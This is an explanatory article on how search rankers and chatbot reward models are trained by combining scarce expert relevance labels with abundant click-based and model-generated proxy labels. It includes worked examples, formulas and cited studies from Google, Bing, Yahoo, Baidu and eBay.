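# Training rankers and AI models on a few expert labels and many behavioural labels

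## Expert labels, behavioural labels and how they train a ranker or a model

Search engines, social media feeds and chatbots all rely on models that engineers train on labelled examples of good and bad results. *Expert labels* come from trained people who read a page or an answer and judge it against written guidelines. Users supply *behavioural labels* without meaning to when they click, copy, react or come back the next day, and engineers infer from these actions whether the result was any good. Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, while behavioural labels accumulate as the service runs. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) describes a research dataset from the Chinese search engine Baidu that holds over 1.2 billion search sessions with clicks and 397,572 query-document pairs annotated by experts, or roughly 3,000 sessions for every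 expert judgement.

More recently, companies have added *automated labels*, which a model produces in place of a human judge. Behavioural and automated labels are both *proxy labels*, cheap substitutes for a careful person's judgement. Anyone using them has to decide when they are good enough to replace that judgement.

### What a ranker does

A *ranker* is a model that takes a query and a set of candidate documents, scores each document, and sorts them by score. Its inputs, called features or signals, are numbers that describe each pair of query and document, such as how often the query's words occur on the page or how many other sites link to it. *Are Click-through Data Adequate for Learning Web Search Rankings?* (Dou, Song and colleagues, 2008) studied a commercial search engine that had hundreds of features for each pair. Google uses over 100 raw signals, according to notes of a call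 between its vice-president of search and an expert witness (U.S. Department of Justice, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak*, 2025). It aggregates the raw signals into top-level signals and combines those into a single score, which determines the order of the links. A feed works in much the same way, with a user in place of the query.

With so many signals, nobody can sensibly set all the weights by hand, so engineers fit them to labels.

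### Graded judgements and what they cost

Experts usually label search results with a grade. In the data of Dou and colleagues, human experts rated each document from 0 (bad match) to 4 (perfect match), judging about 30 documents for each of 12,000 queries. A short scale makes raters more consistent but loses information, because two documents with the same grade count as equal even if one is visibly better. The grading guidelines can be long; Google's ran to more than 170 pages when *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) described the practice.

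Google says it has more than 10,000 raters. In one year, it ran 383,605 search quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side experiments with them. These numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of pages that Google says no human workforce could rate regularly.

Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft published a rare price comparison of four sources of relevance labels at the search engine Bing, with the typical crowd worker as the baseline. They measured accuracy by agreement with people who had run the searches themselves.

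| Source of labels at Bing | Accuracy against typical crowd | Cost | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | +24% | 8 times | 1/100 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times | 1/15 |
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 times |

By these figures, an employee's label cost 160 times as much as one from GPT-4. Thomas and colleagues caution that the numbers depend on Bing's own contracts and training. The numbers also date from the GPT-4 generation of models. The accuracy column somewhat favours the model, because Microsoft chose its prompt for agreement with searchers' own labels and then measured accuracy against the same kind of label.

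It is less clear how far rater grades shape rankings directly. Google says publicly that it uses raters' responses to evaluate changes and that they do not directly affect rankings. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), ruling on remedies in the antitrust case against Google, found that RankEmbed, one of Google's main ranking models, relies on a redacted percentage of 70 days of search logs and on scores from human raters. The two accounts are compatible if "directly" means that no page moves up or down because of its own rating. But raters' scores still help train a model that ranks everything, and in that sense Google already trains on both kinds of label.

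### From behaviour to labels

Services log more than clicks. The District Court lists how long a user hovers over a link and how quickly the user returns from a page, and the Baidu data also include whether a result scrolled off the screen. Google's Navboost, a table of how often users click each document for each query, uses 13 months of data. The court equates this to more than 17 years of the data Bing receives.

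Recorded behaviour becomes a label only when someone chooses a rule for converting it. An engineer might count a click as a success only if the user stayed on the page for thirty seconds, or give a chatbot's answer a 1 for a thumbs-up and a 0 for a thumbs-down. In search, these rules most often produce a *pairwise preference*, a statement of the form "for this query, A is better than B". Dou and colleagues used a very crude rule. They added up 46 days of clicks for each query and document, then recorded a preference for one document over another whenever it had more clicks for the same query.

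An older rule, from Joachims and colleagues, treats a result the user clicked as better than any result above it that the user skipped in the same search. This accounts for people reading from the top, but Dou and colleagues point out that every pair it produces contradicts the order on the screen, so a ranker could satisfy all of them by reversing the list.

Click counts favour results that already rank at the top, because users click those more. This is *position bias*, and the field of *unbiased learning to rank* tries to correct for it. An early Google signal had this bias. It compared how often a link appeared with how often users clicked it. For the query "currency conversion", the signal would have kept a reasonable first link in first place even if it was no better than the second.

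Missing clicks are also hard to interpret. Hager and colleagues found at least one click in only 47 per cent of a large sample of the Baidu sessions. A user who clicks nothing may have found the results useless, or may have read the answer in the summary and left. Clicks are also spread unevenly over documents, so a large number of clicks can cover relatively few documents. For the 10,000 training queries of Dou and colleagues, experts had judged 313,316 documents, while users had clicked only 71,170, less than a quarter as many.

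Expert grades are easier to turn into preferences than behavioural labels are. If document A has grade 4 and document B has grade 2, then A is preferred to B. Thirty graded documents yield 435 such pairs, minus any ties. Once converted to preferences, expert and behavioural labels have the same form.

### How a label enters training, and how DCG scores the result

Training needs a *loss*, a number that is large when the model's output disagrees with the labels and small when it agrees. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, a little at a time, to bring the loss down. Dou and colleagues trained with RankNet, a method for pairs. Suppose the label prefers A to B, and the ranker currently gives them scores a and b. RankNet converts the gap between the scores into a probability that A belongs above B:

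P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The loss is −ln P. If the ranker has the pair in the wrong order, with a = 1 and b = 2, then P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training raises a and lowers b. When they reach 2.5 and 1, P is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. A preference from a trained rater and one from last month's clicks have the same effect on training unless someone adds a weight. Other losses apply to single documents, such as the squared difference between a score and a grade, or a penalty for predicting a low chance of a click where a click occurred.

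A ranker can also use behaviour as a feature instead of a label. If click counts are an input and the ranker is trained to predict expert grades, training can give the counts little weight where they mislead. A ranker trained to predict clicks doesn't have expert grades to correct it in this way. Google seems to agree. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, the company uses Navboost as a signal but avoids simply predicting clicks, because clicks are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a better user experience.

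To judge a finished ranking, researchers commonly use *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG). It takes the grade of each document, divides it by a discount that grows with the position, and adds up the results:

DCG = sum over positions i of grade / log₂(i + 1)

The discount is 1 in first place, 1.58 in second and 2 in third. Three documents with grades 4, 2 and 0 therefore total 4 + 2/1.58 + 0, or 5.26, in the best order. If the ranker swaps the first two, the total is 2 + 4/1.58 + 0, or 4.52. Normalised DCG divides the total by the best possible total so that queries can be compared, which gives 0.86 here. Many companies use 2^grade − 1 instead of the plain grade, which penalises mistakes about excellent documents more heavily, and the same swap then scores 0.74.

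DCG changes only when documents swap positions, so a small change to one document's score usually leaves DCG unchanged and provides no gradient for training. This is one reason to train on pairs and keep DCG for evaluation. DCG also depends on the grades being right. Dou and colleagues gave every unjudged document a 0, as is common, so finding a good page that no expert has read adds nothing to a ranker's DCG.

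### Reward models

A chatbot writes its answer instead of picking one from a list, so its developers need a *reward model*, which can score text nobody has seen before. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one, and train the model to score that answer higher. The loss is typically the one above, with answers in place of documents. The labels may come from experts, users' reactions or another language model.

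Developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot's language model. The language model generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from where it started. The people who supplied the labels play no part in this stage. If they preferred long answers, the reward model will tend to give longer answers higher scores, and the language model will become wordier. Too much of this training can lower the answers' real quality even as their scores rise, which is called over-optimisation.

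Google, at least, has so far used search logs less for language models than for rankers. The District Court found that Google does not use click and query data to pre-train its Gemini models because it judged the benefit not worth the cost. Google does use "Search data" to train the model that writes its AI Overviews, but the court heard no explanation of what kind or how much. A chatbot that looks things up on the web still depends on a ranker to choose the pages it draws on.

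### Random and systematic error

A *random error* does not depend on the item, so it averages out over many labels. For example, a user's thumb may slip and open the wrong link, but the next slip is as likely to favour some other link. Tired raters make similar errors. Expert labels can be quite inconsistent. Thomas and colleagues cite a study by Scholer and colleagues in which assessors who saw a document a second time agreed with their own first label only 52 per cent of the time.

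A *systematic error* depends on some feature of the item, and collecting more labels does not remove it. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a person who types a company's name to find its website. Raters who do not recognise this kind of query may prefer an informative article about the company. A thousand more raters with the same misunderstanding would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The misunderstanding does far less damage if just one rater in a large and varied pool has it, because the other raters' labels outweigh that rater's.

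Automated labels are prone to this because one model with one prompt may produce all of them. Thomas and colleagues compared GPT-4 with trained assessors on 3,000 pairs of query and document. With one of its best prompts, the model labelled 44 per cent of the pairs not relevant, compared with 33 per cent for the assessors. Running the same prompt again would hardly change that difference. They also prompted the model to imitate five raters at once and averaged the scores, but on average this reduced agreement with the assessors. The model generated the five scores one after another in a single run, so they were not independent.

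### Which target the labels should serve

Expert labels can also be wrong, because a rater has to guess what a stranger wanted from two or three words. Thomas and colleagues therefore treat the searcher as the authority, and Bing collected about 2.5 million pairs of results that real searchers had marked as better and worse during their own searches. GPT-4 matched labels of this kind better than Microsoft's employees did. If Microsoft had taken its employees' grades as the truth, it would have counted every disagreement with them as the model's mistake. Microsoft reports that retraining parts of the ranker on the model's labels then brought about six months' worth of improvement in relevance in one step.

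Searchers' own judgements also have limits. Thomas and colleagues concede that an attractive caption or an unreliable page can sway the searcher. The problem is worse in a feed, because people open things they later wish they had skipped, and a click records only the opening. Sometimes the company also wants something that individual searchers' satisfaction doesn't measure. After reports that the query "did the Holocaust occur" returned a Holocaust denier's page as the top link, Google changed its search to put reliable results first. That standard is based on accuracy, so it would apply even if deniers' pages drew more clicks.

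A label is therefore biased only relative to a stated target. A click log may accurately record what people clicked but be a badly biased measure of what helped them. A rater can follow all 170 pages of guidelines and still be wrong about what the searcher wanted. If behavioural labels agree with expert labels 80 per cent of the time, either may be wrong in the other 20 per cent, and only a third source, such as the searcher, can settle which.

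## Ways of training on both kinds of label

Engineers can combine expert and behavioural labels in six main ways. The resulting rankings differ most on queries where the labels conflict or where only one kind exists. For example, when clicks favour one page and an expert's grade favours another, the method largely determines which page the ranker puts first.

Suppose, for example, that people search for "how to remove a tick". Page A comes from a health service and gives correct but rather dull instructions. Page B has a better headline but gives bad advice, which is to burn the tick off with a match. An expert would place A above B. In the click log, 80 per cent of the preferences between the two pages favour B.

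### Expert labels first, then clicks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2008), engineers at Yahoo, set out this order in a patent application of May 2007, *System and Method for Learning Balanced Relevance Functions*. They wanted to keep the experts' stable standards and add information that a few experts would miss. Clicks reflect current films, fashion and events, and can show that users in one region want a different page from users elsewhere.

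The first stage trains a base model on expert grades. Yahoo's version uses boosted decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions about a page's features until the page arrives at a leaf, and each leaf has a weight. A page's score is the sum of the weights of its leaves, one from each tree. In the second stage the trees stay as they are, and only the leaf weights change to fit users' preferences. The new weights w are those that minimise

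(1/n) × sum of the losses on n user preferences + λ × ‖w − w₀‖²

Here w₀ stands for the expert-trained weights, and ‖w − w₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. λ controls how heavily the second stage penalizes moving away from the experts' model. If λ is zero, the second stage fits the clicks as closely as the trees allow, while a very large λ means the weights hardly move.

One of the two losses in the application is the squared error in the gap between two pages' scores. The target gap is +1 if users preferred the first page and −1 if they preferred the second. At each step, the algorithm picks a preference at random, moves the weights to bring the gap closer to its target, and pulls all the weights part of the way back towards w₀. The steps get smaller as training goes on.

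For the tick query, suppose that all the trees but one send both pages to the same leaf. In the remaining tree, page A's leaf has a weight of 0.4 and page B's has −0.4, so the experts' model puts A ahead by 0.8. Clicks alone would put B ahead by 0.6, which is the average of the targets when 80 per cent of preferences favour B. If these were the only clicks in the log, the minimum of Yahoo's objective would be at

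B's lead = (2 × 0.6 − λ × 0.8) / (2 + λ)

This is a weighted average of the two opinions. With λ = 1, B leads by 0.13 and the bad advice comes first, but with λ = 2, A leads by 0.10. The formula contains a 2 because two leaf weights can change. If more trees separated the pages, that number would be higher and the same λ would do less to preserve the experts' order.

A real log covers millions of queries whose pages share leaves, so clicks on lurid headlines for other queries could raise page B's score even if nobody searched for ticks. The penalty is also a rather crude safeguard. The second stage doesn't use the grades themselves, and the penalty measures only how far the weights have moved, so changing a weight that rests on thousands of expert grades is penalised no more than changing one that rests on five.

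Chen and colleagues therefore train several tuned models and check each against both kinds of label. They call the score for this check the *B measure*:

B = 2μν / (μ + ν)

In the version they describe, μ is normalised DCG on the expert grades and ν is the share of user preferences that the model orders correctly. B is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model cannot score well by doing very well on one and badly on the other. A second version has a parameter α that makes users' preferences count α times as much as expert grades:

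B_α = (1 + α)μν / (αμ + ν)

The figures in this table are invented to show how the choice works.

| Candidate model | μ (experts) | ν (users) | B | B with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-trained, no tuning | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Light tuning (large λ) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.738 | 0.725 |
| Heavy tuning (small λ) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.715 | 0.735 |

The lightly tuned model scores higher with equal weights, and the heavily tuned one scores higher with α = 2. Neither kind of label inherently takes priority, so the engineer determines which model wins by choosing α.

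Even α = 1 may not be neutral, because a gain of 0.05 does not mean the same thing on both scales. A ranker that orders pairs at random gets about half of them right, while a careless ranking can still have a normalised DCG well above 0.5. B is also an average over queries, so a model can score higher on it while getting the tick query wrong. The patent application contains no test results, and it is not evidence that Yahoo ran its search engine this way.

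### Clicks first, then expert labels

The two stages can also run in the opposite order. Engineers first train a model on the click log, which has enough data to train a large model, and then continue training it on expert grades, which is usually called fine-tuning. Entrants in the WSDM Cup, a competition on Baidu's search data, used this order. Fine-tuning normally uses small steps, or a penalty like Yahoo's, so that a few thousand expert-graded queries don't erase what the model learned from the clicks.

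In the tick example, page B is ahead by 0.6 after the click stage. If an expert has judged the two pages, the expert's preference for A becomes a target of −1 for B's lead, and the formula above applies with the roles exchanged. If no expert has judged them, and no judged page elsewhere shares the relevant leaves, fine-tuning does not change their order.

| Training order | Result with λ = 1 | Result with λ = 2 |
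|---|---|---|
| Experts, then clicks | B ahead by 0.13 | A ahead by 0.10 |
| Clicks, then experts (pages judged) | A ahead by 0.47 | A ahead by 0.20 |
| Clicks, then experts (pages not judged) | B ahead by 0.60 | B ahead by 0.60 |

A large λ protects the weights learned from whichever labels the model trains on first. Raising λ as a precaution therefore protects what the model learned from experts only when the expert labels come before the clicks.

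The bottom row is worrying because experts judge only thousands of queries, while users type billions. Fine-tuning on expert labels overrides what the model learned from clicks only on pages the experts graded and on similar pages. If the fine-tuning data contain many health queries, the model may learn to prefer pages like A in general, but if they contain hardly any, it will still rank those pages by what it learned from clicks.

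The tick query is an example that favours experts. For a query about a film that came out last week, an expert's grade from last month may be out of date. Local search is also hard for experts, because an editor can't easily judge whether a flower shop is a good recommendation in a neighbourhood they have never visited. Moon, Dupret and colleagues (2010), in *User Behavior Driven Ranking without Editorial Judgments*, tested how well a ranker trained only on clicks would work in Yahoo's local search. They trained one ranker on 1.8 million sessions with clicks and another on up to 141,238 grades from editors, then compared both with the hand-tuned ranker already in service.

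The editor-trained ranker beat the old ranker by 7.9 per cent on DCG, measured with new editorial grades, and the best click-trained ranker beat the old one by 4.9 per cent. On live traffic the click-trained ranker did better than the editor-trained one, with users clicking the top result 3.4 per cent more often. Each ranker did better on the kind of label it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show which was better for the people searching. Moon and colleagues say that DCG is biased towards the editor-trained ranker and that comparing click rates is tricky. Their result still suggests that a click-trained model is a reasonable starting point for fine-tuning, at least in local search.

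The result also depends on how engineers turn clicks into labels. In the same experiment, the weakest click-trained ranker learned from the same sessions as the others but scored 1 per cent below the old ranker on DCG. Embedding models, which turn a query and a page into lists of numbers and compare the lists, are also affected. *Pairwise Judgment Formulation for Semantic Embedding Model in Web Search* (2024) reports that, on the log of a major commercial search engine, the conventional rules for making preference pairs were not the best ones for training such a model. Experts who fine-tune a model afterwards start with one already shaped by these choices.

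### One loss with a weight on each source

Engineers can also skip the stages and train on everything at once. Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2020), in *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning*, give the usual form, in which a share a of the loss comes from trusted labels and the rest from untrusted ones:

total loss = a × expert loss + (1 − a) × click loss

If the losses use squared errors and an expert has judged the two tick pages, A comes first whenever a is above 0.375. If no expert has judged them, the click loss again determines which comes first, unless expert judgements of similar pages change the order.

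The share a is hard to set because the two sources differ so much in size. If every label in the Baidu data counted equally, the search sessions would far outweigh the expert grades. Engineers can average the loss within each source before choosing a. With a at one half, each expert grade then counts about 3,000 times as much as a session. The model trains repeatedly on the same small set of graded pages at high weight, and it may start to memorise them.

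The experts' influence also depends on whether an engineer counts grades or preference pairs. In *Query-Level Learning to Rank Using Isotonic Regression*, Zheng, Zha and Sun converted 115,278 expert grades from a commercial search engine into about 1.2 million pairs. Weighting every pair equally therefore gives the experts about ten times the influence they would have if the engineer counted grades. Zheng and colleagues also describe a subtler way to favour experts. Their method sets a larger target gap between scores when the grades are further apart, so the target is 4 for "perfect" against "bad". The target is only 1 for a preference that doesn't come from grades, such as one from clicks. Their experiments used only expert grades, so they don't show how well this works on a mixture of labels.

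A more basic weakness of a fixed share is that it applies equally to good and bad clicks. Nodet and colleagues warn that untrusted labels may carry no information about the wanted judgement, or may even contradict it. Training then keeps adjusting the model to reduce a loss that can't be reduced, which disturbs what it learns from the experts. Lowering 1 − a, the weight on clicks, limits the harm but also reduces what the model learns from useful clicks. Meta has applied weights later in chatbot training, to the scores of separate reward models, which involves similar choices.

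### Behaviour as an input feature

The designs so far use clicks to help define the right answer, but a ranker can instead use them as evidence for predicting it. Agichtein, Brill and Dumais (2006), in *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information*, gave a ranker dozens of facts about users' behaviour as inputs and trained it to predict expert grades. They collected more than 12 million interactions over eight weeks from consenting users of a major search engine. Human judges graded over 83,000 results for 3,000 queries on a six-point scale. They used 1,500 of the queries for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

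Some inputs already account for position bias. Besides the raw number of clicks on a result, the ranker receives the difference between the result's click rate and the rate expected at that position. Suppose users normally click the top result 50 per cent of the time and the fifth result 6 per cent of the time. A top result with a click rate of 40 per cent then deviates by −10 points and a fifth result with a rate of 12 per cent by +6, although the top result gets many more clicks. Other inputs record how long users stayed on the page and whether that was longer than usual.

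Because the target is an expert grade, the model can learn to discount misleading behaviour. Agichtein and colleagues report that behavioural data improved the accuracy of competitive ranking algorithms, measured against expert labels, by 31 per cent in the best of their comparisons. They tested only on results the search engine had already ranked highly.

However, the experts have only loose control over the ranking. Their grades determine how much clicks count on average, but clicks then affect the score of every page, including pages that no expert has read. If clicks and grades mostly agree in the training queries, the ranker will learn to score pages with more clicks higher. Page B will then benefit from the clicks its headline attracts, unless some other input, such as short visits, lowers its score. Its visits may not be short, since a reader who believes the advice about the match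 may well stay to the end.

More than half of web search queries are unique, according to Agichtein and colleagues. For these queries, the ranker has no past behaviour to use as input and must rely on its other inputs. Training on clicks as labels has an advantage here, because the learned weights also apply to queries that nobody has typed before.

Agichtein and colleagues also tried a cruder combination, which keeps two separate rankings and merges them. If a result ranks O in the original list and I in a list based on behaviour alone, its merged score is

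w / (I + 1) + 1 / (O + 1)

and a result without any recorded behaviour gets only the second part. Take a result that is first in the original list and fourth by behaviour, and another that is fifth in the original list and first by behaviour. With w = 1 the former wins, by 0.70 to 0.67. With w = 3 the latter wins, by 1.67 to 1.10. As w grows very large, every result with clicks moves above every result without them, and behaviour has the last word.

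### Learning from a trusted and an untrusted set

A more ambitious approach is to learn how the behavioural labels are wrong. Nodet and colleagues call the general problem *biquality learning*. A model has to learn from a trusted and an untrusted set of labelled examples, without anyone having to assume in advance what is wrong with the untrusted set.

Two quantities describe how hard the problem is. The first, p, is the share of examples with trusted labels. For Baidu it would be about 0.03 per cent, counting each session as one example. The second, q, measures how useful the untrusted labels are for learning the trusted ones. It ranges from 0, where the untrusted labels are useless (though their items may still help), to 1, where all labels are equally good and engineers can pool them. Most click logs presumably fall somewhere between, and engineers cannot work out q from p alone.

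The best-known method of this kind is *gold loss correction*, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*. It starts by training a model on the untrusted labels alone, so that the model predicts which cheap label an item would get. It then runs this model on the trusted items, whose true labels are known. Averaging the predictions over all items with true label i gives one row of a table C, in which each entry estimates a probability:

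C_ij = P(cheap label is j, given that the true label is i)

A second model then learns to predict the true labels. On trusted items, training compares its predictions directly with the experts' labels. On untrusted items, training first uses C to convert the model's predictions of the true label into predictions of the untrusted label, then compares those with the untrusted label in the data.

Suppose the table for a search engine shows that users click 40 per cent of relevant pages and 10 per cent of irrelevant ones. The second model estimates that a page has an 80 per cent chance of being relevant. The expected chance of a click is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 34 per cent. If nobody clicks, the loss is −ln 0.66, or 0.42. Without the correction, the loss would be −ln 0.2, or 1.61, because training would use the 80 per cent as the chance of a click and treat the missing click as a label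 of "irrelevant".

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on six datasets by corrupting the labels at eleven strengths, from no corruption to total corruption. They kept 5, 10 or 25 per cent of the labels clean and trusted. The table shows the approximate average error rate, in per cent, over all strengths, trusted shares and types of corruption.

| Dataset | Trusted labels only | All labels, no correction | Gold loss correction |
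|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.0 | 30.6 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 29.4 | 42.6 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 67.3 | 53.7 | 30.2 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 35.6 | 38.3 | 23.3 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 28.5 | 35.0 | 22.0 |
| Twitter (parts of speech) | 25.3 | 41.5 | 18.4 |

On five of the six, adding the corrupted labels without correction was worse than leaving them out, but adding them with the correction helped on all six.

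The gains were often largest when the corruption had a simple pattern. In one test on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent trusted labels, the corruption changed labels from each class to one particular other class, and correction cut the error from 53.2 to 6.2 per cent. If a source always labels cats as dogs, its labels are nearly as good as correct ones once the table shows the swap. But the table can't recover the information lost when labels are replaced at random. On the Twitter data with random corruption and 10 per cent trusted labels, the error with correction was 22.3 per cent, barely better than the 23.6 per cent from the trusted labels alone.

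These results may not carry over to clicks, because the researchers generated the corrupted labels from the same kind of table that the method estimates, so the chance of an error depended only on the true class. With clicks, it also depends on things like the page's position. Users might click a relevant page 60 per cent of the time in first place and 3 per cent of the time in tenth, and a single table would average the two. An engineer could estimate a table for each position, but each table would need its own expert grades. This also works only for causes of error that the engineer knows about and can measure, and databases don't record which headlines are misleading.

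The share of trusted examples was also far higher in the experiments than it is in search. This may matter less, because the table's accuracy depends on the number of trusted examples in each class, and a few hundred thousand grades are plenty for a small table.

For errors that depend on the item, Nodet and colleagues point to methods that weight each cheap label separately. One of them trains a model on the trusted set and another on the untrusted set, and gives each untrusted label the weight

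P(label, according to the trusted model) / P(label, according to the untrusted model)

If the expert-trained model gives page B a 10 per cent chance of being relevant and the click-trained model gives it 60 per cent, a click that marks B as relevant has a weight of 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. A missing click on B has a weight of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. These weights bring the final model closer to what the experts would judge, even on pages they have not read, provided that the expert-trained model is right about those pages. Because that model learned from the small set, the method is least reliable where there are fewest expert labels. Prediction-powered inference also uses a small trusted sample to correct less reliable labels, but it improves the estimate of some quantity instead of training a model.

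### A language model that imitates the raters

The remaining approach uses the expert labels to produce more labels. Engineers give a language model the raters' guidelines, or fine-tune it on the raters' grades, and check its labels against grades it was not given. If the agreement is good enough, they have it label millions of pairs and train the ranker on those labels. The language model is usually too slow to score every candidate page while a user waits, so the ranker has to be a smaller model that learns to reproduce its labels. Training a smaller model this way is called *distillation*.

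Before large language models, the first step was hard to do with few expert labels. Hendrycks and colleagues compared their correction with an earlier method that trains a network on the trusted labels and then uses it to help relabel everything else. On CIFAR-100 with random corruption and 5 per cent trusted labels, the earlier method had an error of 87.5 per cent, against 48.8 per cent for leaving the corrupted labels alone. It did better than no correction only with 25 per cent trusted labels, when the errors were 39.8 and 45.4 per cent. At 5 per cent, the network had about 25 trusted images per class to learn from, too few for it to relabel the rest well. A language model has already learned a great deal about pages and queries, so it needs expert labels mostly to learn the standard to apply, which should take far fewer of them.

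Microsoft's work at Bing followed this pattern, except that its engineers chose the prompt by how well its output agreed with searchers' own labels. *LLMDistill4Ads* (2025) describes a more recent example from eBay, where a system recommends which searches sellers should bid on to show their listings beside the results. Such systems commonly treat click logs as ground truth, although position bias makes a missing click poor evidence that an item doesn't match a search. eBay distils a language model's signals through a *cross-encoder*, a smaller model that reads two texts together and scores how well they match.

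A language model can judge a listing that no buyer has seen, and in search it can apply the guidelines to a page that no rater has opened. If the guidelines require accurate medical advice and the model can recognise wrong advice about removing a tick, it gives page B a low grade regardless of its clicks. In this design, the language model's grade is final for almost every item. Experts correct it only on the sample they check, and only if somebody acts on the disagreements. If the model gives high grades to confident but wrong advice, it will do so on thousands of similar pages, and a modest random sample may include hardly any of them.

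### RankEmbed and current practice at Google

Large search engines can use more than one of these designs. Google uses behavioural data both to train RankEmbed and as a ranking input through Navboost.

Google's rivals may soon be able to train on some of the same data. In September 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the company to share certain user-interaction data with qualified competitors, though it narrowed the datasets the plaintiffs had asked for. *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy*, an article on the advertising trade site PPC Land, reports that the training data to be shared include search logs and quality raters' scores. A rival with only the logs could train on clicks but would have to hire its own raters to correct or check the result.

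RankEmbed is trained on both logs and raters' scores, but that is not enough to determine which label prevails when the two conflict. The model could be trained on both together with a single weighted loss, or trained first on the logs and then fine-tuned on the scores. A health page with a misleading headline could rank differently under each method, even with the same data.

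## Why random errors average out and systematic errors do not

All of these designs train on some wrong labels. The damage depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the errors favour some items over others.

### Random flips keep the order

Suppose page A would satisfy 70 per cent of the people who type a query and page B would satisfy 60 per cent. Call this share the page's relevance, p. Each label is a yes or a no, and with probability e an accident such as a slipped thumb turns it into its opposite. A page then gets a yes in two ways. The correct label is yes and survives, with probability p(1 − e), or the correct label is no and flips, with probability (1 − p)e. Adding the two gives

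expected label = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 30 per cent of labels flip, A's expected label is 0.58 and B's is 0.54. A is still ahead, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04. Any two pages keep their order as long as e is below one half, because the expected label then rises with p. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it the order reverses.

The smaller lead takes more labels to detect. For A's lead to be twice its standard error, an engineer needs about 180 clean labels per page, or about 1,230 if 30 per cent of them have flipped. Near p = 0.5, flips hardly change the variance of a label, but they shrink every difference by the factor 1 − 2e. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so each noisy label is worth about (1 − 2e)² of a clean one, which is 0.16 when e is 0.3 and 0.01 when e is 0.45. Baidu has roughly 3,000 search sessions for every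 expert judgement, so even labels worth 0.01 each would add up to 30 clean ones, provided that their errors are random.

Errors don't have to be equally common in both directions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on the automated checkers that reward language models for correct answers, uses the more general factor

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

and the expected label becomes the false positive rate plus J times p. In the earlier example, users clicked 40 per cent of relevant pages and 10 per cent of irrelevant ones. J is then 1 − 0.1 − 0.6, or 0.3, and the expected click rates of A and B are 0.31 and 0.28. Users ignore most relevant pages, and the click log still puts A first.

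### A headline that adds clicks

If labels are again flipped 30 per cent of the time, but page B has a better headline that adds 0.1 to its click rate, B's expected label rises to 0.64, above A's 0.58. The table shows the approximate chance that A has the higher average label.

| Labels per page | Random flips only | Flips and B's headline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.3% |
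| 10,000 | over 99.9% | practically 0% |

With few labels, luck sometimes puts A first despite the headline. More data removes the luck and leaves the wrong answer.

Random errors also make it easier for a systematic error to reverse the order of the pages, even though they favour neither page themselves. The flips shrink the real difference between the pages from 0.10 to 0.04 in the click log, and the headline's effect is added on top. B's headline therefore has to add only a little more than 0.04 to put B ahead, instead of more than 0.10.

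An error that affects every page equally does not change the ranking. If both pages had the better headline, their expected labels would be 0.68 and 0.64, and A would still rank first. The size of the error can differ between queries, as long as it is the same for all pages under one query. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models trained on graded preferences. A systematic shift in the ratings hardly changed their performance on two benchmarks. Replacing 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the labels with random ones gave accuracies of 80, 76 and 72 per cent on one of these benchmarks, and replacing all of them lowered accuracy to 53 per cent, close to chance.

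An error shared by all the labels matters when a system uses the scores themselves as well as their order. For example, a search engine that shows a direct answer only if its predicted quality exceeds a threshold would show too many answers if every label were too high.

### What unlimited proxy labels are worth

Biased proxy labels can still help an engineer who has only a few expert labels. Suppose the engineer wants to estimate one number, such as the share of searchers a page would satisfy. The average of n expert labels with standard deviation s has a mean squared error of s²/n. The average of a very large number of proxy labels has practically no random error, but it is off by a bias of b. Its squared error is b², and collecting more proxy labels doesn't lower it.

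If the engineer gives the proxy average a weight of w and the expert average the rest,

mean squared error = w²b² + (1 − w)²s²/n

The best weight is w = (s²/b²) / (n + s²/b²), and the error is then

s² / (n + s²/b²)

This equals the error of n + s²/b² expert labels alone. However many proxy labels there are, together they are worth s²/b² expert labels. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.05, that is 100 expert labels.

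| Expert labels | Typical error, experts alone | Typical error, best combination | Weight on proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 50% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 20% |
| 2,500 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 | 4% |

The first proxy labels provide most of the benefit. If one proxy label also has a standard deviation of 0.5, then 1,000 of them are worth 91 expert labels and 10,000 are worth 99. At Bing's prices, where an employee's label cost as much as 160 from GPT-4, the first 1,000 proxies would cost about as much as six employee labels. The next 9,000 would cost about as much as 56 and add the value of only eight expert labels. At that point, reducing the bias helps far more than adding data, since halving b raises the most the proxies can be worth from 100 expert labels to 400.

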